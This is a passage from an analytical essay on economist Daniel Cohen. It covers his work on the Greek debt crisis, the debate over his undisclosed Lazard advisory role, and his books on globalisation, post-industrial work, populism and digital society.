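He explained the comparison with research by one of his students. When an agency downgrades a country, borrowing costs rise sharply, but when it upgrades one, they hardly fall. Many large investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating, so a downgrade can make them all sell at once, and they are slow to return. Greece's debt, a little over 100 per cent of GDP, had seemed reasonable as long as investors treated it as domestic debt. After the downgrade they treated Greece like an emerging economy. Cohen welcomed the new European stabilisation fund and wanted the euro area to consider how to keep its members from losing their lenders so suddenly.

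In *La crise grecque. Leçons pour l'Europe*, Cohen (2011) gave the argument a formal basis. He followed the crisis from autumn 2009, examined the role of the agencies and built a model of self-fulfilling debt crises. If a panic can push a country that would otherwise have paid into default, a guarantee from its neighbours may prevent the default and cost them little. He used this reasoning to justify rules for financial solidarity within the euro area.

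Anton Brender, an economist at the asset manager Dexia who spoke after Cohen at the conference, accepted that markets had made things worse but put more of the blame on governments, which had signed a pact to limit deficits and then ignored it. When investors examined the accounts, Greece had the largest deficit. Brender's account better explains why the crisis began there. It also points to the main difficulty with solidarity, which is that guaranteeing the debts of a country that cannot pay moves the loss to other taxpayers. The size of the 2012 write-down suggests that panic was not Greece's only problem, although two years of recession and high interest rates had made its debt harder to bear. Brender also wanted a European fund that could buy government bonds, so he and Cohen disagreed less about the remedy.

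### A commission and a laboratory

In 2021 Cohen served on the commission on long-term economic challenges that Blanchard and Tirole led for President Emmanuel Macron. Tirole called him one of its most active members. An article from the Université populaire de Toulouse objected that all the members were mainstream economists who accepted a neoliberal consensus, including a general confidence in markets. Cohen was a mainstream economist by training and method, but his earlier comparison of the rating agencies to the gold standard suggests that he had less confidence in markets than the article claimed.

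In the spring of the same year, Cohen came up with the idea for the Finance for Development Lab, a research group on the debts and financing of developing countries. He chaired its steering committee until he died. In *Mourning Daniel Cohen, Our Co-Founder, Chair, Mentor and Friend*, Kessler (2023) wrote that Cohen wanted the Lab to serve those countries and work with their own research institutes so that international institutions would hear their proposals. Kessler traced the Lab's approach both to Cohen's research and to his experience advising borrowing governments on debt restructurings.

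### What he told the public about Lazard

Cohen wrote columns for the weekly *L'Obs* and for *Le Monde*, and he sat on *Le Monde*'s supervisory board from 2010 to 2021. Pigasse was one of three investors who bought control of the newspaper in 2010. The Anglo-American Press Association of Paris (AAPA, 2012) introduced Pigasse in April 2012 as both head of Lazard in France and co-owner of *Le Monde*. For part of this time, a senior colleague of Cohen's at the bank was also an owner of the paper that printed his columns. This gave readers another reason to want to know about Cohen's link to Lazard, though it doesn't show that Pigasse got him the board seat or influenced what he wrote.

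Lambert complained that they often weren't told. His article was about economists who appeared in the media as academics while holding posts in finance. He wrote that Cohen was "discreet" about being a senior adviser to Lazard, which was advising Greece, but not about being a professor. Mauduit went further in *Les imposteurs de l'économie*. According to Next Finance, he counted Cohen among economists with close ties to Parisian finance and claimed that finance had in effect made a takeover bid for the CAE. For about eight years, Cohen was both a member of the council and an adviser to Lazard. But Olivier, the reviewer, found that Mauduit had not shown how such ties changed what economists thought.

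Lambert judged French economists by an American Economic Association rule that took effect in January 2012. It required authors in the association's journals to name any interested party that had paid them $10,000 or more in the past three years. The association also urged members to do the same in newspapers and on the radio. France had no obvious body to enforce such a rule on everyone who comments on the economy. According to a CAE note on the profession, anyone there may call themselves an economist without a diploma or membership of a professional order.

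Two public appearances support Lambert's complaint. At the September 2010 conference, four months after Lazard had confirmed its work for Greece, the programme listed Cohen as "economist, director of CEPREMAP", and he spoke about Greece without mentioning the bank. The same programme gave Brender's post at Dexia, so the organisers were willing to name a financial employer. In 2014 the European Central Bank published a biography that listed his professorships, his post at CEPREMAP and his column in *Le Monde*, but not his post at Lazard. The hosts may have written these descriptions, though speakers commonly supply their own. Chassany and Westbrook did report the Lazard post, and Lambert accepted that such connections were "not exactly secret".

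Lambert printed replies from other economists but none from Cohen. Artus said few economists in the euro area had links to finance. Jean-Hervé Lorenzi, who worked for a Rothschild bank, denied that how he earned his living influenced his judgement. In a 2014 television debate that the media-criticism group Acrimed transcribed, one speaker called it the worst of manners to denounce experts by publishing what they earn, and asked what academic standing one of the accusers had to condemn Cohen. The speaker defended Cohen's reputation but didn't address whether audiences should have known about his link to the bank.

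Landais gave a better defence in his tribute. He wrote that, for Cohen, nobody could study the debts of developing countries without becoming directly involved in renegotiating them. This argument has some merit, because much of a restructuring happens in meetings like the one in December 2011, and an economist who has only read the contracts will miss it. But this is a reason to do the work, not to leave it out of an introduction. If anything, an audience that knew about Cohen's experience of negotiations would have found his opinions on Greece more interesting.

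### Whether the work changed his views

Lambert suspected that economists with posts in finance end up defending banks. That fits Cohen poorly, because Lazard's clients were the debtors, who were negotiating against the banks. If the post biased him, it would more likely have made him favour European loans to indebted governments and negotiated settlements that earned Lazard a fee. It might also have made him slower to ask whether Greece's debt was legitimate, a question that Nicolas Postel, of the French Association of Political Economy, raised in Lambert's article.

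Cohen held the main elements of his position before he joined the bank. In the early 1990s he argued that some debts were worth writing down, and by 2003 he had written the CAE report on preventing and resolving debt crises. The 2011 article on Greece cites a 2004 paper by Cohen and Portes whose title refers to "destabilizing 'market discipline'". In 2015, he and Villemot published their finding that self-fulfilling crises were rare in developing countries. The result was awkward for Cohen because he had based the case for European solidarity on such crises, and a paid advocate would have had little reason to publish it.

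This continuity makes it unlikely that Lazard's money changed his opinions, though the bank may have hired him partly because he held them. It is harder to rule out that working for Lazard affected what he left unsaid. In his September 2010 talk, he discussed Greece's debt at some length but never mentioned reducing it, although he had spent years studying debt reduction. Lazard had publicly ruled out a restructuring that May. Cohen may have agreed, as most European officials did at the time, or he may have felt bound to protect a client whose borrowing costs could rise sharply after a careless remark. His listeners could not consider the second possibility because nobody had told them that he worked for the bank.

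## What his books argue about globalisation, work and digital society

Cohen published books for the general public from 1994 until his death. In most of them he asked why many people in rich countries felt insecure even though those countries were richer than ever. He usually looked for the answer in technology and the way firms organise work. This led him to defend trade against its critics in the 1990s and, by 2022, to criticise social networks.

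### Trade, technology and the countries left out

In *The Wealth of the World and the Poverty of Nations*, first published in French in 1997, Cohen (1998) argued that rich countries had transformed the nature of work by themselves, which had made jobs insecure and opened the way for globalisation. He saw practically no basis for the fear, shared by many people in the West in the 1990s, that competition from India, China and the former Soviet Union would bring down the welfare state. In his view, people who blamed foreign trade would misdirect their efforts to defend social protection.

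The British economist Adrian Wood had argued the opposite in *North-South Trade, Employment and Inequality* (1994). He thought trade had greatly reduced demand for unskilled workers in rich countries, partly because firms facing cheap imports had found ways to use less labour. If so, trade had caused some of the damage that economists attributed to technology. But manufactured imports from poor countries were then worth only around 2 per cent of rich countries' GDP, and most economists agreed with Cohen.

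The surge in China's exports, known as the "China shock", soon made it hard to maintain that the fear of trade was practically groundless. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets in the United States according to how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. The worst-hit places lost jobs and income, and few people moved away. Cohen's explanation is a good candidate for the other three-quarters of the fall, but he had underestimated how badly trade could hurt particular places.

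Trade and technology may not be separate causes, either. Richard Baldwin argues that information technology made it much cheaper to move ideas across borders (University of Exeter, *Richard Baldwin*, 2017). On this account, technology caused much of the new trade. Today's wealthy nations had raised their share of world income from 20 to almost 70 per cent between 1820 and 1990, but it then fell back to its 1900 level.

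In 2004, in *Globalization and its enemies*, Cohen argued that modern media showed the poorest people a prosperity that they wanted but could not reach. He therefore thought the truth might be closer to the reverse of the critics' claim that globalisation exploited poor countries or forced Western values on them. He called the globalisation of his day "immobile". Immigrants made up only 3 per cent of the world's population when he wrote, down from about 10 per cent in 1913. Goods also travelled less than people imagined. *Why are some nations poor and some nations rich?*, by Zuckerman, repeats a calculation that Cohen borrowed from the economist Jeffrey Frankel. The American economy was a quarter of the world's, so without borders Americans would buy three-quarters of their goods abroad, but they bought only 12 per cent there.

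Cohen used the textile industry to question the idea of exploitation. Indian workers earned a fifteenth of American wages and needed only 8 per cent more hours to make the same cloth, but their cloth wasn't extremely cheap because energy, credit and cotton cost more in India.

Cohen drew on his research with Soto to explain why poor countries produce so little. A worker's output depends on schooling and experience, on machinery, and on how efficiently the whole economy is organised. Poor countries reach about 65 per cent of the rich countries' level on each. Because the three multiply, a worker there has 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27 per cent, of the resources of a worker in a rich country, which roughly matches an income gap of four to one. Improving only one of the three would leave most of the gap. With machinery as good as a rich country's, for example, the figure would rise only to 42 per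 cent. Private investors may not supply that machinery either. Computerising a grocery shop may pay in New York, but customers in Lagos are too poor to cover the cost. Cohen concluded that the rich countries were neglecting the poorest ones more than exploiting them.

Benjamin Powell, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected that Cohen hardly mentioned property rights, the rule of law or economic freedom. He pointed to Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which had embraced capitalism and quickly grown richer. The omission is a real gap, because Cohen's percentages measure how far behind a poor country is without explaining why, and his third factor is largely whatever schooling and machinery leave unexplained, which could include bad courts and insecure property. But the governments of South Korea and Taiwan also directed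 much of their countries' industrial growth, so these examples don't prove the case for free markets.

Powell also attacked Cohen's case for cancelling poor countries' debts. Cohen thought cancellation would make lenders ask in advance who was going to repay them. Powell replied with figures from the economist William Easterly showing that 41 indebted poor countries had 33 billion dollars of debt forgiven between 1989 and 1997 and took on 41 billion in new borrowing. The countries that received the most relief borrowed the most. This counts against Cohen's argument, although the neediest countries would probably have received more relief and more loans anyway.

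### After the factory

Cohen did not think trade was the main cause of insecurity, so he looked for causes inside the rich countries. In *Nos temps modernes* (2000), he argued that computers had made work more intense, rather than ending it as was popularly predicted, because employees now had to handle several tasks at once. He thought mental strain was replacing the physical exhaustion of the assembly line.

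In *Trois leçons sur la société post-industrielle* (2006), Cohen argued that the industrial firm had both produced goods and protected its workers. Engineers, assembly workers and cleaners had the same employer, so a union could bargain for all of them and they shared in the firm's gains. He named five changes that had broken this arrangement: information technology, a new organisation of work, the revolt against hierarchy in the 1960s, the power of shareholders from the 1980s, and the arrival of China and India in world trade.

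His 2018 book, *Il faut dire que les temps ont changé…*, describes a working class that has moved out of big industry into driving, warehouses and small trades, where people deal directly with customers (Baudelot 2019, *An Economist Sounds the Alarm*). The old solidarity has gone, and nothing in this economy has replaced the factory as a source of social ties. Cohen argues that a company like Netflix or Google can double its sales without doubling its staff, whereas work that requires someone to be physically present can only expand by adding workers, so these jobs multiply but stay badly paid.

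Baudelot, a sociologist who broadly admired the book, thought Cohen pushed the contrast between past and present to an extreme. He was right about the past, since Cohen's evidence for a social compromise in the industrial age includes the Grenelle agreements of 1968, which French employers and unions reached only because millions of people were on strike. The contrast is also sharper in the United States, where the share of national income going to the richest 1 per cent rose from 10 to 20 per cent, than in France, where it rose much less. The prediction of a severe shortage of jobs looks wrong so far. By 2023 the share of working-age people in France with a job was the highest since records began in 1975. Cohen's argument about the quality of jobs and the isolation of workers doesn't depend on that prediction.

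### Desire, growth and the planet

*Homo economicus* (2012) challenged the central figure of economic theory, a person who rationally calculates what is best for himself. According to the BnF, the book sold more than 100,000 copies and is about the conflict between cooperation and the market within the same person. In one of Cohen's examples, the director of a blood bank offered donors a bonus, and their number fell. They had been giving out of generosity, and the bonus turned the donation into a transaction that was a bad deal for them.

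The story is memorable but not typical. Writing in *Science* in 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for blood donors and found that 18 of the 19 rewards had increased donations. Most were things like gift cards and days off, so cash might still deter donors. But standard theory predicts behaviour here better than Cohen's example suggests.

*Le monde est clos et le désir infini* (2015) asked whether modern societies could manage without growth. Cohen doubted it, because people compare themselves with others and with their own past. Growth lets everyone hope to rise, so it calms social conflicts even if nobody ends up satisfied. Keynes had expected technical progress to solve humanity's economic problem by about 2030 and leave people free for better things than work. According to Kireyev's *Souffrance de la croissance envolée* (2026), Cohen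 replied in his posthumous book that humanity is like a walker who never reaches the horizon. He wanted societies to redirect desire by making work more meaningful, changing what is free and what is for sale, and reviving international cooperation.

Kireyev objected that economics has lost its focus if it must also deliver happiness. The evidence on happiness challenges Cohen more directly. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that the relationship continues at high incomes. Wealth seems to do more good than the image of the walker implies, although comparing countries doesn't prove that further growth will make France happier.

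Lipietz, a former Green member of the European Parliament, complained that Cohen had overlooked ecology. The philosopher John Gray had made a similar criticism of the 2004 book in an otherwise admiring review in The New York Review of Books. Cohen thought that growth from dividing labour more finely eventually runs out, while growth from innovation is in principle unlimited. Gray answered that both need large amounts of energy, which in practice meant fossil fuels. If so, Cohen's remedy for the poorest countries, a fuller share in globalisation, might be physically impossible. France and several of its neighbours have since cut their emissions while their economies grew, but global emissions, which were Gray's concern, have continued to rise.

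The complaint applies more to the earlier books than to the later ones. In "The climatic clock", a section of the chapter on the century's crises in *Homo numericus*, Cohen asks why people who know about the danger don't act. He blames their rivalry and their preoccupation with immediate problems. In the posthumous book, he warns of ecological collapse. But he came to climate late, treated it as one crisis among several, and never gave it as much attention as debt or work.

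### What drives populist voting

*Les origines du populisme* (2019), which Cohen wrote with Yann Algan, Elizabeth Beasley and Martial Foucault, looks at the isolated workers of the 2018 book as voters. It uses a large survey by Cevipof, a political research centre in Paris, of voters in the 2017 French presidential election. Besides the usual factors of income and education, Cohen and his colleagues looked at how satisfied people were with their lives and how far they trusted other people in general.

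People who were dissatisfied with their lives tended to vote against the established parties, either for Marine Le Pen on the far right or for Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left. Mélenchon's voters were fairly trusting and wanted redistribution, whereas Le Pen's voters distrusted people in general, not only immigrants. This helps explain why many poor voters did not support the left, since someone who thinks strangers will cheat has little reason to pay for their benefits. Among satisfied voters, the more trusting preferred Emmanuel Macron and the less trusting preferred the conservative François Fillon.

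In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart instead explained populism mainly as a reaction by older and socially conservative people against the spread of liberal values. The French results don't rule this out, since distrust of strangers and hostility to social change may often go together, and a survey of attitudes at an election can't show which came first. But their explanation doesn't fit Mélenchon's voters well, who were dissatisfied but not socially conservative.

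Economic shocks also matter. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2018 that western European regions more exposed to Chinese imports had moved further towards nationalist parties. Trade therefore seems to be one source of the discontent Cohen was studying, although he had largely cleared it of blame in 1997.

### *Homo numericus*

In his 2022 book, Cohen presented digital technology as the successor to the assembly line. Most people in rich countries now work in services, where it is hard to raise productivity because the work takes place between people. A teacher can help only so many pupils in an hour. In *L'homo numericus, fils de Dylan et Thatcher*, Cohen explained to Paquot that digital technology gets round this by changing the relationship between those people. A recorded lesson can reach any number of pupils, and software can sort thousands of job applications before an applicant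 meets anyone. The summary of the English edition, *Homo numericus* (Cohen, 2024), describes the aim as cutting costs by doing without face-to-face contact.

Paquot's title refers to Bob Dylan and Margaret Thatcher because Cohen thought digital society inherited a dislike of hierarchy from the 1960s and the extension of markets into every part of life from the 1980s. In the passages that Agence Europe's *Homo numericus* translates, he describes the result as a society of isolated individuals who build false communities to escape their isolation. Teenagers spend 40 per cent of their waking lives in front of screens, and people go online for beliefs that suit them rather than for information. Private companies watch what everyone does to find out what they might buy, rather than to silence them as in Orwell's *1984*. Firms, unions, political parties and newspapers lose their influence.

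Cohen wrote that "technologies have not taken control of our lives" but amplify tendencies that already exist. Jordan notes in *Homo Numericus* that Cohen traced much of the loneliness and resentment to the earlier outsourcing that had broken up working-class life.

Cohen saw some hope in digital society, which he thought could be the first to be both equal and secular. In his classification, hunter-gatherer societies were equal and religious, farming societies hierarchical and religious, and industrial societies hierarchical and secular. The power of a few very large companies is an obstacle to digital equality, and Cohen acknowledged that the digital economy was creating new inequalities.

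On artificial intelligence, the book starts from the role of emotion in human thought. Cohen argued that feelings and desires move people to act, and that people reason badly about statistics because they jump to causes. Machines, in his view, can process far more data but cannot give meaning to what they do. He therefore proposed leaving heavy statistical work to machines and keeping for people the tasks that need common sense, especially in dealing with others. He also worried about who would be responsible when an automated diagnosis or a driverless vehicle went wrong. Cohen was discussing the book on the radio by September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Language models now do many tasks he would have reserved for people, so his division of labour fits the machines of its time, though better performance does not show whether a machine can give meaning to its work.

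In 2018 Cohen had called for measures including closer supervision of the large technology companies, limits on the sale of personal data, more transparent algorithms, days without the internet and a universal income. In *Homo numericus* he put more weight on institutions. He wanted social legislation to cover gig workers and regulators to rate news providers for reliability. He argued that universities, hospitals, new kinds of unions and a press free of fake news would give people something to trust again.

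Jordan thought these remedies thin. Any criteria for judging a newspaper reliable would be political, and a rating might deepen the divisions it was supposed to heal. Some institutions have also lost trust through their own conduct, and Cohen did not explain how they would win it back. This is the book's weakest point, at least on the press. The proposal on gig work has had more success. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that presumes a platform to be an employer if it controls how people work.

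In *الإنسان الرقمي والحضارة القادمة*, a review of the Arabic translation, Atana (2026) complained that the book was journalistic, used concepts without examining them and had no notes for checking its claims. The English edition has references, but the complaint about concepts still applies. Cohen moves quickly from screens to loneliness to populism, and each step needs its own evidence.

Some of that evidence came in 2025, when Hunt Allcott and colleagues published two experiments with about 35,000 American social network users. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election reported slightly better moods, with an improvement of 0.06 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.04 for Instagram. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. But someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, so an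 experiment of this kind could miss much of the social change that worried Cohen.

His claim about hostile public debate has some experimental support. In a study published in *Science* in late 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much political hostility people saw on the network X. After ten days, those who saw less felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

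The evidence on isolation is less clear. Klotz (2026), in *Le capitalisme de la solitude*, treats loneliness as a new business for technology companies and compares the excess deaths among chronically lonely people to those among people who smoke 15 cigarettes a day. The comparison is a reason to take loneliness seriously, but it does not show that technology causes loneliness. In a study released in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more.
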